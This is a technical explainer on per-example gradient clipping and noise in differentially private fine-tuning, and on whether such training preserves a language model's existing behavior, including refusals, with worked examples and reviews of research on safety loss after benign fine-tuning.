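# Per-example gradient clipping in private training and its effect on a model's existing behavior

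## Private training, fine-tuning and the behaviors at stake

Differentially private training trains a machine learning model so that no single training example can change the result by much. Developers use it mainly to adapt an existing language model to sensitive data. The original model usually has behavior worth keeping, such as recalling facts, handling unusual cases and declining to help with crimes. The behavior that remains after the adaptation is its retained behavior. Private training is meant to protect the people in the data. Its effect on retained behavior is a separate question, and most of the evidence on it is indirect.

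A language model is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, a loss measures how far the model's output is from an example's target output. The gradient of the loss gives how quickly the loss would rise as each weight increased, and the training program moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The program usually averages the gradients of a batch of perhaps 20 or 128 examples before taking each step. A full pass through the data is called an epoch.

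Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a very large body of text, usually on a much smaller dataset for a particular job. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a method that trains far fewer numbers. It leaves each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices L and R, so that the model computes with W₀ + LR. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank (the inner width of L and R) of 16, it trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The model's behavior depends on the sum, and a small correction can still change that behavior a good deal.

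### What the privacy guarantee covers

Take a training procedure M, a dataset d, and a second dataset d′ that differs from d by one example, present in one and absent from the other. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come from randomness inside the procedure. Epsilon and delta make up the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. Delta is a small allowance for failure, and *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) advises keeping it below one divided by the number of examples. Epsilon mainly determines how strong the guarantee is. At ε = 3 the factor e^ε is about 20, so an outcome with a 0.1% chance when the example is absent has at most about a 2% chance (plus δ) when it is present. At ε = 8 the factor is nearly 3,000,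 and for that same outcome the inequality rules out almost nothing. The bound describes the worst case and actual leakage may be far lower, but "differentially private" means little without stating the budget. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives official advice from NIST, the US standards agency, on judging such guarantees.

The differential privacy inequality compares two training runs, one with an example and one without, rather than the model before and after fine-tuning. A procedure that always returned the same model with every refusal erased, regardless of its data, would satisfy the definition with ε and δ both zero.

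Differential privacy does not stop a model from learning what many examples have in common. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives the example of a medical study that finds smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premiums may rise as a result, but they would have risen whether or not that smoker took part, so by this definition the study has not violated the smoker's privacy. Similarly, if thousands of fine-tuning examples all push a model toward answering whatever it is asked, differential privacy permits the model to learn that behavior. The bound also loosens quickly for groups of examples. Setting δ aside, the factor for k examples is e^(kε), which is about ten trillion for ten examples at ε = 3.

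### How private fine-tuning became practical

The standard algorithm for private training is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Later work builds on the version that Abadi and colleagues set out in 2016. At each step, DP-SGD shortens any per-example gradient longer than a clipping threshold C, then adds random noise whose scale is C times a noise multiplier σ.

For some years, private training worked poorly on language models. The total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of trained weights, and the common view was that in a large model it would overwhelm the signal from the examples. Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, traced much of the problem to settings carried over from ordinary training. They started from large pretrained models and used big batches with high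 learning rates. Big batches help because training adds noise only once per batch, however many examples the batch contains. They also reworded classification tasks as filling in a missing word, which is close to what the models had done in pretraining. To save memory, they found a way to compute the length of each example's gradient without storing the gradient itself, which brought memory use almost down to the level of non-private training. Their best models came from a threshold so low that clipping shortened nearly every gradient, although clipping is usually described as a limit on outliers.

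In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2022) instead used DP-SGD to train LoRA and similar small add-ons. They trained under 1% of the parameters of RoBERTa-Large, a text model, and reached 87.8% accuracy at ε = 6.7 on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 90.2%, a gap of 2.4 points. The gap was 4.1 points for the smaller RoBERTa-Base.

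Both groups tested clipping and noise together and measured performance on the new task. They mostly used RoBERTa and GPT-2, which had no trained refusals, so neither set of results is direct evidence of whether private fine-tuning preserves them.

### Refusals, and what benign fine-tuning does to them

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, including harmful text. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests. In instruction tuning, they show the model requests paired with good answers, which for harmful requests are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Meta used both methods on Llama-2-7b-Chat. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used instruction tuning on a small scale in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They had GPT-4o write an explicit refusal to each of about 10,000 harmful queries, then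 trained on the pairs.

Researchers measure the model's safety by giving it a fixed list of harmful requests and having a judge, normally another language model, mark each answer safe or unsafe. The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of unsafe answers divided by the number of requests, so lower is safer. The name is a little misleading because there may be no attacker. The score depends on the judge, the list and the random seed.

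Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, first showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. They wrote 330 harmful requests covering 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate, a strict form of attack success rate (ASR), counts only the 5s. One epoch on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, raised Llama-2-7b-Chat's harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly, a similar dataset, raised it from 0.6% to 12.1%. Fine-tuning the same model on only 100 harmful examples raised the rate to 80%.

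Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the benign experiment with LoRA on Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They used five random seeds for each pairing of model and dataset, for 150 saved models in all. Harmfulness rose substantially in every case. When they kept the questions but fine-tuned Llama on answers it had written itself, most of the increase disappeared. The increase therefore seems to come from content or formatting that is new to the model, and probably not from updating the weights alone.

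More recent figures from Guo and colleagues are worse for full fine-tuning and, at first sight, reassuring for LoRA.

| Source | Model | Benign fine-tuning | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Full, Alpaca, 1 epoch | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI's service, Alpaca, 1 epoch | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Full, 100 Alpaca examples | 6.2% | 75.4% |
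| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | LoRA, 100 Alpaca examples | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | LoRA, 5,000 Alpaca examples | 6.2% | 44.8% |

The 75.4% comes after only 25 updates (five passes over 100 examples in batches of 20). Those updates also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. After 5,000 examples the score was 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on a four-choice test. With LoRA, the score barely changed at 100 examples and was still 65.3% at 5,000, even though the model had lost many of its refusals by then.

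This result is common but not universal. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five benign datasets with LoRA. Safety generally dipped in the first two epochs and then improved, and both of their 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they began. None of these experiments on refusals used DP-SGD, so they show that fine-tuning can change a model's refusals but not whether private training protects or damages them.

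### Protection or distortion

Per-example clipping could protect refusals if they fail when the weights move too far in a bad direction, and if a minority of examples with long gradients accounts for much of that movement, because clipping shortens exactly those gradients. Qi and colleagues provide some support for the first condition. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more harm in their tests, and they suggest large, unstable updates as a possible reason. On the role of individual examples, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on different fifths of Dolly, 3,000 examples each. The fifth with the longest gradients raised ASR from 2.1% to 18.4%, compared with 12.7% for a random fifth and 5.8% for the fifth nearest the median gradient length. They describe a safety basin, a region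 of weights within which an aligned model stays safe, with edges so sharp that one large step can carry the model out where several small ones might not.

That makes protection plausible, though the experiment removed examples rather than clipping their gradients. In the same study, standard gradient clipping was not enough. The damage also does not come only from the most suspect examples. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data, its ASR still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. That test sorted examples by gradient direction, not by gradient length.

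Private updates could instead distort what the model already knows. Clipping shrinks long gradients and leaves short ones unchanged, so the resulting steps are shorter and can be biased away from the direction of the true average. Noise then changes every trained weight, including any that matter for refusals but not for the new task. With C and σ fixed, going from 100 million trained weights to 8 billion makes the noise vector about nine times as long. Yu and colleagues warned that adding noise to all the weights could result in "unlearning the knowledge learned during pre-training", especially where data is scarce. They favored small add-ons partly because these limit the noise to a few directions.

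Li and colleagues found that larger models did better under private training, and that methods that trained fewer weights did not reliably beat full fine-tuning. But success at the new task is weak evidence about whether the model's old behavior survived. Training keeps correcting errors on the new task, but if noise weakens the model's refusals, nothing in a benign dataset corrects them.

### Clipping, noise and learning less

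Simply comparing a DP-SGD run with an ordinary one cannot show how clipping alone affects a model's existing behavior, because the comparison mixes three effects. Clipping changes how much each example counts, and noise moves the weights at random. A privately trained model has also usually learned less of its new task, so it might preserve refusals only because it has changed less.

Clipping, noise and learning less of the new task could each explain why a privately fine-tuned model keeps its refusals, and each needs its own comparison. Training with per-example clipping and no noise isolates the effect of clipping, though it gives no privacy guarantee. Raising the noise level σ while holding the clipping threshold fixed isolates the effect of noise. The control for learning less is an ordinary run with a lower learning rate or an earlier stop, chosen to reach the same score on the new task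 as the private run. If the ordinary run preserves refusals equally well, there is no reason to attribute the result to clipping or noise specifically.

Private training can make safety scores hard to interpret in practice. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reports that DP-SGD fine-tuning, at privacy budgets from ε = 4 to ε = 100, sharply reduced how much training data an attacker could extract but lowered math accuracy by between 67.1% and 91.4%. Accuracy fell by at least two thirds even at ε = 100, which requires far less noise than ε = 4, so noise may not be the whole explanation. Clipping or poorly chosen training settings could account for part of the loss. Those models might well have scored favorably on a refusal test, and it would have been hard to say why. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that all fine-tuning research should read safety scores beside task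 accuracy. This check is especially important for private training because it so often reduces accuracy.

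## How clipping each example's gradient changes an update

Clipping in DP-SGD can turn the whole update toward some examples and away from others, whereas the added noise averages to zero and so pushes the weights in no particular direction over many steps.

### One step of DP-SGD

Take a dataset of N examples, a model with weights w, and a learning rate η. One step goes like this:

1. Sample a batch. Each example enters it independently with probability B/N, so B is the expected batch size and the actual size varies a little.
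2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each example in the batch separately.
3. Multiply each gᵢ by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖), where ‖gᵢ‖ is its length. A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C, and a shorter one stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add a random number to each coordinate of the sum, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σC.
6. Divide by B.
7. Subtract η times the result from the weights.

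In one line, with z for the noise:

w ← w − (η/B) · [ Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + z ],  z ~ N(0, σ²C²I)

Setting σ = 0 and C = ∞ gives back ordinary training, as *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) points out.

Removing one example changes the sum in step 4 by at most C, so noise on the scale of C can hide whether the example was included. *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (Lee and Kifer, 2020) explains that without clipping, a single record can have an enormous gradient in a deep network, and noise large enough to mask the worst case would make the computation useless.

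The privacy budget depends on σ, the sampling probability, the number of steps and δ. With a sampling probability of 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues calculated ε = 1.26 after 100 epochs (10,000 steps) and ε = 2.55 after 400. The clipping threshold does not enter the calculation, because the noise grows and shrinks with it. A developer can halve C and keep the same ε, which leaves C free to be tuned for accuracy. (Strictly, trying out several values of C on the private data uses up some privacy too. Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Clipping*, note that most experimental work ignores this.)

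### Clipping before averaging, and after it

Non-private training often clips gradients too, to stop an occasional huge one from badly damaging the model. Clipping the batch's average gradient is usually enough for that purpose, according to *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* (2026). This can produce quite a different update from clipping each example's gradient.

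Suppose a model has two weights and a batch holds three examples, with gradients (0.5, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 10). The two ordinary examples would change the first weight slightly, and the unusual one would change the second weight a lot. Suppose also that the clipping threshold C is 1 and that no noise is added.

| Method | Gradient used for the update | Length | Angle from the first axis |
|---|---|---|---|
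| No clipping | (0.33, 3.33) | 3.35 | 84° |
| Batch clipping | (0.10, 1.00) | 1.00 | 84° |
| Per-example clipping | (0.33, 0.33) | 0.47 | 45° |

Batch clipping shortens the step without changing its direction, so the unusual example still dominates. Per-example clipping reduces that example's gradient from 10 to 1 before combining it with the others. The update to the second weight falls to a tenth of its size, while the update to the first stays the same.

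Clipping rescales individual gradients without changing their directions, but it can change the direction of their sum. Lee and Kifer compute exactly the same sum faster by multiplying each example's loss by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) and then taking one gradient of the weighted total. Clipping is thus a form of reweighting in which the program recalculates the weights at every step. In the three-gradient batch, the weights are 1, 1 and 0.1.

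Whether this helps a model keep its old behavior depends on which weight change would damage that behavior. Per-example clipping removes 90% of the pull on the second weight, so it helps if moving that weight erodes refusals. It gives no protection if moving the first weight erodes them, and it may make things worse once the developer retunes the learning rate. The step has length 0.47 with per-example clipping and length 1 with batch clipping. Raising the learning rate to make the steps equally long would move the first weight about seven times as far as batch clipping does.

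Private training cannot replace per-example clipping with batch clipping without adding far more noise. Under batch clipping, removing one example could reverse the direction of the clipped average, changing it by up to 2C, where C is the clipping threshold. Under per-example clipping, the average changes by at most C/B, where B is the batch size. For a batch of 1,000, batch clipping would therefore need 2,000 times as much noise for the same privacy guarantee.

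Batch size also affects how large the noise is relative to the signal. With σ = 1 and a batch of three, the noise in each coordinate of the average has a standard deviation of 0.33, as large as the clipped signal. With 3,000 examples in the same proportions, the signal is still 0.33, but the noise falls to 0.00033.

### Where training ends up

The clipping bias is the difference between the average gradient and the average clipped gradient. It has little effect in a single step, but if it keeps the same direction for thousands of steps, it changes the model's final parameters.

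*Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) shows that clipping can move a model away from its best solution. It uses a model with one weight, x. Each training example has a target a and a loss of ½(x − a)², so its gradient is x − a. With targets of −3, −3 and 9, the best x is their mean, 1. At that point the gradients are 4, 4 and −8, which average 0. Clipping them to a maximum size of C = 1 turns them into 1, 1 and −1, which average ⅓, so training moves x away from 1.

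The same loss shows how clipping affects x's distance from its starting point. Let x start at 0, representing the original model, and keep C = 1.

With targets of 0, 0 and 6, two examples match the original model at x = 0 and the third is far from it. Ordinary training ends at the mean, x = 2. Clipping limits the third example's gradient to a size of 1. The other two examples each have a gradient of size x in the opposite direction, so training stops when 2x = 1, at x = 0.5, which is closer to the original model than x = 2.

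When the targets are 6, 6 and 0, two examples pull the model away from its original value of 0 and one pulls it back. Ordinary training ends at 4. Clipping limits the pull of the example at 0 to 1. Near the end of training, the other two each pull with force 6 − x, so training stops when 2(6 − x) = 1. This gives x = 5.5, which is farther from the original model than ordinary training would take it.

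Per-example clipping moves the end point from the mean of the targets toward their median, which reduces a minority's influence and can strengthen a majority's. For any C up to 4, the end point lies C/2 from the median, and at C = 4 it reaches the mean. *Tracking the Median of Gradients with a Stochastic Proximal Point Method* (2024) develops this interpretation of clipping as an estimate of the median gradient. As a rough rule for fine-tuning, the interpretation suggests that clipping should help to preserve a behavior when a few examples with long gradients work against it, but should do little for the behavior, or harm it, when most of the dataset works against it.

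Clipping also slows training. With targets of 6, 6 and 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, 30 ordinary steps bring x to about 3.8, while 30 clipped steps bring it only to about 1.3. The clipped run does not pass 4, where the ordinary run settles, until step 111. Fine-tuning often lasts only a few epochs, so clipping might appear to preserve the original model in a short run even if it would change the model more than ordinary training in a longer one.

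Clipping can also stop training altogether. Chen and colleagues give the example of fitting a parameter x to two targets, −3 and 3, with a clipping threshold of C = 1. When x is between −2 and 2, the two clipped gradients are 1 and −1, so they cancel. Ordinary training would bring x to 0 from any starting point, but clipped training leaves x wherever it started in that range, apart from random drift. The original model's behavior is preserved here because the gradients cancel, not because the procedure selects behavior worth keeping.

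### Other ways to clip

Standard clipping leaves gradients shorter than the threshold C unchanged, but several variants also change these short gradients, which could affect how much of its existing behavior the model retains. An example that the model already handles well usually has a short gradient. For instance, if a fine-tuning dataset contains a few refusals that the model would have given anyway, their gradients would be short.

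**Microbatch clipping** divides the batch into small groups, averages the gradients in each group and clips the averages. Groups of one give per-example clipping, and a single group gives batch clipping. A gradient well under the threshold can shrink because of others in its group. With a threshold of 1, if (0.5, 0) shares a group with (0, 10), their average is (0.25, 5), which clipping turns into (0.05, 1.00), so the short gradient loses 80% of its contribution. One example can also reverse the direction of its group's clipped average, so the same privacy guarantee requires twice as much noise. "Micro-batching" often means something else. Li and colleagues use it for splitting a large batch into pieces that fit in memory, which doesn't affect the update if the program still clips each example's gradient.

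**Per-layer clipping** gives each layer its own threshold. In one scheme that Lee and Kifer describe, a network with m layers clips each layer's part of the gradient to C/√m, which keeps the total length within C. Unlike standard clipping, this can change the direction of a single example's gradient. Suppose there are two layers, C = 1, and the gradient's parts have lengths 3 and 0.1. Standard clipping keeps their ratio at 30 to 1, while per-layer clipping shortens the first part to 0.71 and leaves the second unchanged, for a ratio of about 7 to 1. Per-layer clipping can also shorten a gradient whose total length is already below C. For example, a gradient of length 0.8 that lies entirely in one layer exceeds that layer's threshold of 0.71.

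**Adaptive clipping** changes the threshold C during training. One common version sets C to a chosen quantile of the gradient lengths, such as the median, and uses a little of the privacy budget to estimate that quantile. As the model learns and its gradients shrink, the threshold and the noise shrink too. The share of examples clipped stays about the same, but a gradient short enough to be left unchanged early in training may be clipped later.

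**Automatic clipping**, from Bu and colleagues, removes the clipping threshold. Its simplest form, AUTO-V, divides every gradient by its own length, which shortens long gradients and lengthens short ones so that all have length 1. This also widens the zone in which opposing examples cancel, which Bu and colleagues call the "lazy region". Their preferred form, AUTO-S, divides by ‖g‖ + γ, where γ is a small constant, 0.01 by default. Longer gradients then stay slightly longer than short ones, and the very shortest end up near zero. But AUTO-S can multiply a short gradient by up to 1/γ, which is 100 with the default γ.

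**DP-PSAC** is a response to that. Xia, Shen and colleagues, in *Differentially Private Learning with Per-Sample Adaptive Clipping*, trained an image classifier on handwritten digits with DP-SGD at ε = 3 and compared each example's gradient with the average of its batch. Long gradients tended to point the same way as the average. Short ones were often at right angles to it or even opposed to it. Magnifying them therefore pulls the update off course, at least from the point of view of the new task. DP-PSAC multiplies each gradient by

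1 / ( ‖g‖ + r/(‖g‖ + r) )

where r is another small constant. For a long gradient this is close to 1/‖g‖, as in automatic clipping. For a gradient near zero it is close to 1. In between, the multiplier rises to a peak of 1/(2√r − r), which is about 5 when r = 0.01.

With C = 1 and both constants at 0.01, the methods change the length of a gradient as follows.

| Length before | Standard clipping | AUTO-V | AUTO-S | DP-PSAC |
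|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the batch with gradients (0.5, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 10), AUTO-V, AUTO-S and DP-PSAC produce an update about 27 degrees from the majority's direction, compared with 45 degrees for standard clipping. Their update is closer to that direction because they lengthen the majority's short gradients as well as shortening the long one.

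*Curvature-Aware Clipping* (Xu, Ranbaduge and colleagues, 2026) starts from a bound on the clipping bias. Under standard clipping, the bias is at most the mean squared gradient length divided by C. This bound can be very loose. In the three-gradient batch it is 33.5, while the actual bias has length 3. The paper's method changes the shape of the limit, allowing longer gradients in directions where gradients are typically large and shorter ones in the others. It also moves some of the noise into the large-gradient directions, keeping the total variance the same. The method estimates these directions from gradients that already carry noise, so the estimate causes no further privacy loss.

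Xu and colleagues compared their method with standard DP-SGD, AUTO-S and DP-PSAC on nine datasets, using both clipping and noise. The differences in accuracy were mostly small. On MNLI, the sentence-pair test, the four methods scored between 80.3% and 80.6%. The largest gain over standard DP-SGD was 1.3 points, on a set of photographs. Methods that treat short gradients very differently can evidently perform about equally well on a new task. They may still differ in how well they preserve existing behavior, which neither this comparison nor the tests by Bu and Xia and their colleagues measured. If short gradients sometimes come from examples that help preserve existing behavior, AUTO-S would strengthen that effect more than DP-PSAC would. This is only a conjecture, but a refusal test could check it with little effort.

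### Why a lower threshold may not mean smaller steps

In plain DP-SGD with a fixed learning rate, a lower clipping threshold C shrinks the gradients and the steps, so the model changes less. Once C is below the length of every gradient in the batch, halving it halves both the clipped gradients and the noise, and so halves the step. Only the product of C and the learning rate then matters. Bu and colleagues cite an image classifier, trained with DP-SGD, whose accuracy fell from 45% to 31% when the threshold doubled and to 0.1% when it quadrupled. Similar collapses occur without noise (σ = 0), which suggests that overlong steps cause much of the damage.

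Language models usually train with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step for each weight. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square. It then changes the weight by

η · m / (√v + a tiny constant)

If every gradient becomes k times as large, m and √v both become k times as large, so k cancels and the step stays the same. The tiny constant that prevents division by zero normally makes no difference. The privacy noise also scales with C, so that factor cancels too. For automatic clipping, Bu and colleagues prove that the scale of the clipped gradients has no effect on the steps of Adam and similar optimizers, except where weight decay, a steady pull of the weights toward zero, enters through the gradient. For standard clipping, the same holds approximately when nearly every gradient exceeds C. In their GPT-2 text-generation experiments,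 clipping shortened every gradient at every step. On three sentence-classification tasks, it shortened between 20% and 60% of them on average.

Lowering C can still change the weighting of examples. In the three-gradient batch, lowering C from 1 to 0.5 shortens only the long gradient and turns the average from 45 degrees to 27. Below 0.5, all three gradients shrink in proportion, so the average keeps its direction, and under Adam lowering C further has practically no effect.

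Tang, Shpilevskiy and Lécuyer (2023) found in *DP-AdamBC* that noise adds (σC/B)² to Adam's running average of squared gradients. In typical private training, this term is far larger than the gradients' own contribution. Adam divides each weight's update by the square root of the average, so the divisor becomes nearly the same for every weight, about σC/B. Adam then loses its per-weight adjustment and acts like DP-SGD with momentum, at a learning rate divided by σC/B. On a sentence-pair dataset, the two methods had almost identical training losses once Tang and colleagues matched their learning rates. They also trained with clipping but no noise, and added a constant to the divisor. Performance got worse as the constant grew, so the larger divisor does harm even without random noise in the updates.

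Suppose that noise dominates the divisor for the same three gradients. Lowering C from 1 to 0.5 halves the unusual example's clipped gradient, but it also halves the divisor, so that example moves the model as far as before. The noise also moves the model as far as before. The two ordinary examples keep their full gradients, so with the smaller divisor they move the model twice as far.

This matters for any claim that a low threshold preserves a model's existing behavior by keeping its updates small. Li and colleagues got their best results with very low thresholds, but they used Adam. The total movement of the weights also depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the noise, so C alone is a poor predictor of it.

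### What theory proves for a fixed threshold

Convergence theory is about whether training eventually brings the gradient of the loss to zero. In fine-tuning, that is the loss on the new task, so a convergence proof doesn't directly establish anything about old behavior. The proofs do show when clipping bias disappears and when it cannot.

Clipping the gradient of the whole dataset causes no lasting bias. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, show that it only slows the early phase of training. The gradient keeps its direction, and it eventually becomes shorter than the threshold. Clipping individual gradients is different, because they can remain long and disagree with one another even where their average is zero. For any fixed threshold C, there are problems on which training stalls with a remaining gradient of about

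min(s, s²/C)

where s is the spread of the individual gradients around their average. No better general guarantee is possible under their assumptions. In the case with targets of 0, 0 and 6, the spread is 2.8, and at the clipped end point of 0.5 the remaining gradient is 1.5.

This error remains even with more training steps, a lower learning rate, or the large batches that private fine-tuning relies on. Larger batches do reduce the randomness from sampling and the effect of the privacy noise. Koloskova and colleagues show that the error also occurs in DP-SGD.

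Under a stronger assumption, a high enough threshold removes the bias. In *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping*, Mukherjee and Liu (2026) assume that no individual gradient differs from the average by more than a fixed amount b. If the threshold C is greater than b and the steps shrink at a suitable rate, training with clipping and noise converges with probability 1. On average, the clipped gradient still points downhill, and it is at least 1 − b/C times as strong as it would be if the program clipped the average itself. In both three-target examples b is 4, which is also the threshold at which the clipped end point reaches the mean.

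The assumption is hard to satisfy because a single outlier in the dataset can make b very large, as Koloskova and colleagues remark about earlier proofs of this kind. The theorem also requires a high threshold, while low thresholds work best for language models.

Raising C also reduces accuracy by increasing the noise. *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* (Vatan Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this trade-off for any fixed threshold, even when extreme gradients are common. It proves that, with high probability, the loss after K steps approaches its minimum at a rate of roughly 1/√K, but only to within a certain distance. Part of that distance comes from clipping bias, and in the high-threshold case this part shrinks as C rises. Another part comes from privacy noise and grows with C and with the square root of the number of weights. Earlier proofs of this type showed convergence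 to the exact minimum by letting C increase with the number of steps, which in private training would keep increasing the noise.

The bias can also vanish at low thresholds if the gradients are symmetric. Chen and colleagues prove that when individual gradients are distributed symmetrically around their average, the average clipped gradient never points against the unclipped average. Proofs for automatic clipping have relied on the same kind of condition, which *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) calls restrictive. To test how realistic it is, Chen and colleagues trained two small image classifiers with DP-SGD and projected the gradients onto random planes. The gradients were clearly asymmetric at the start and became more symmetric over the epochs, which may explain why DP-SGD often works despite its bias. But those networks learned from scratch on balanced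 image datasets. A fine-tuning dataset is asymmetric by construction if a small group of its examples has gradients that oppose the rest, and the effect of clipping on refusals would matter most in such a dataset.

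## How far clipped and noisy updates can move a model

Clipping limits the length of each step, so in plain DP-SGD it also limits how far the weights can move over a whole training run. This limit gives less protection than one might expect, because Adam removes it and because whether a model keeps refusing depends heavily on the direction in which its weights move.

### The data's part and the noise's part

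Each step of DP-SGD adds noise to the sum of the clipped gradients and moves the weights by η/B times the result. Over T steps, the total movement is the clipped gradients' contribution plus the noise's contribution.

Each clipped gradient has length at most C, and a batch holds about B of them. The gradients can therefore move the weights by at most about ηC per step. If every step pointed the same way, the total after T steps would reach the limit:

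data's part ≤ η · T · C

The noise has no strict limit, but its typical length is easy to predict. At each step, every trained weight receives a random change with standard deviation ησC/B. Changes from different steps are independent and partly cancel, so after T steps the standard deviation has grown by a factor of √T rather than T. The length of the whole noise vector is √d times the typical change in one weight, where d is the number of trained weights. Zhang and Xie (2026), in *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?*, give the single-step version, an expected squared length of dσ²C²/B² before the learning rate. After T steps,

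noise's part ≈ η · σ · C · √(T·d) / B

Take η = 0.001, T = 1,000, C = 1, σ = 0.6 and B = 1,024.

| Movement | 10 million LoRA weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data, one step (limit) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Noise, one step | 0.002 | 0.049 |
| Data, 1,000 steps (limit) | 1 | 1 |
| Noise, 1,000 steps | 0.06 | 1.55 |

With 7 billion weights, the noise in a single step is about 49 times as long as the longest possible step from the data. Steps from the data can keep pointing the same way, so their total can grow faster than the total noise. At these settings, the furthest the data could move the model exceeds the movement from noise after about 2,400 steps.

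The figures 0.06 and 1.55 are distances in different spaces. The LoRA figure measures movement in the thin matrices L and R, but the model computes with W₀ + LR. A change in R changes the effective weights by L times that amount, which may have a larger or smaller norm than the change in R itself.

The limit on the data's contribution is also loose, because it assumes that all the clipped gradients point in the same direction at every step. In the batch of three from the previous section, the average of the clipped gradients had length 0.47, below the maximum of 1. The limit is not specific to private training, since batch clipping at the same C also keeps every averaged gradient within C and so gives the same bound of ηTC. Unlike batch clipping, per-example clipping changes the direction of the averaged gradient.

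### How Adam, learning rates and long runs undo the limit

Both parts are proportional to ηC, so halving C and doubling the learning rate leaves both unchanged.

Adam breaks the connection with C altogether. When privacy noise dominates its divisor, as Tang and colleagues found in typical private training, Adam divides each update by about σC/B. This multiplies both parts by B/(σC), which is about 1,700 in the worked example:

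data's part ≤ about η · T · B / σ

noise's part ≈ η · √(T·d)

With Adam, the clipping threshold no longer affects either the limit on how far the data can move the model or the size of the noise. At the same learning rate of 0.001, the data's limit rises from 1 to about 1,700, and the noise in 7 billion weights rises from 1.55 to about 2,600. A developer would normally choose a much lower learning rate for Adam, but then the learning rate, rather than the threshold, keeps the model close to its starting point.

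Longer runs raise the limit too. Ten thousand steps instead of 1,000 would allow the data to move the weights by up to 10, while the noise would grow only to 4.9 if σ stayed the same. But keeping σ the same would weaken the privacy guarantee. In the calculations by Abadi and colleagues, four times as many steps roughly doubled ε. To keep ε fixed over four times as many steps, a developer would need about twice the σ. The noise's contribution and the data's limit would then both grow fourfold.

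Training fewer weights shortens the noise vector without changing the privacy budget, which doesn't depend on the number of weights trained. Zhang and Xie's method trains only the weights with the largest estimated gradients and freezes the rest. In an image classifier trained from scratch, a tenth of the weights accounted for 86.4% of the gradient's squared length. Training a tenth of 7 billion weights would cut the noise in the worked example from 1.55 to 0.49. The data could still move the model by up to 1, with all of that movement in the weights being trained.

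### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), Peng, Chen and colleagues tested how much the weights of aligned models can change at random before they stop refusing harmful requests. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. For each model, they drew a random number for every weight and rescaled the numbers so that the change in each layer was as long as the layer's own weight vector. They then added α times this change, with α between −0.5 and 0.5, and gave each altered model 80 harmful requests from the AdvBench list. They counted an answer as a successful attack if it contained no refusal phrase.

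Near α = 0, the attack success rate stayed at the original model's level. Farther out, it jumped almost like a step function. Peng and colleagues called the flat region the safety basin. All four models had one, though its width and depth varied. Llama-2-13B-chat had a wider basin than the 7B version.

When moved in one random direction, Llama-2-7B-chat still refused to write a tutorial on computer viruses at α = 0.25, but at α = −0.25 it started to give one in fluent English. At ±0.5 it produced gibberish. Counting refusal phrases would score that gibberish as a successful attack, but a separate safety classifier gave a similar basin. The model's text stayed fluent until α passed about 0.4 in either direction, so refusals can evidently disappear while the model still works.

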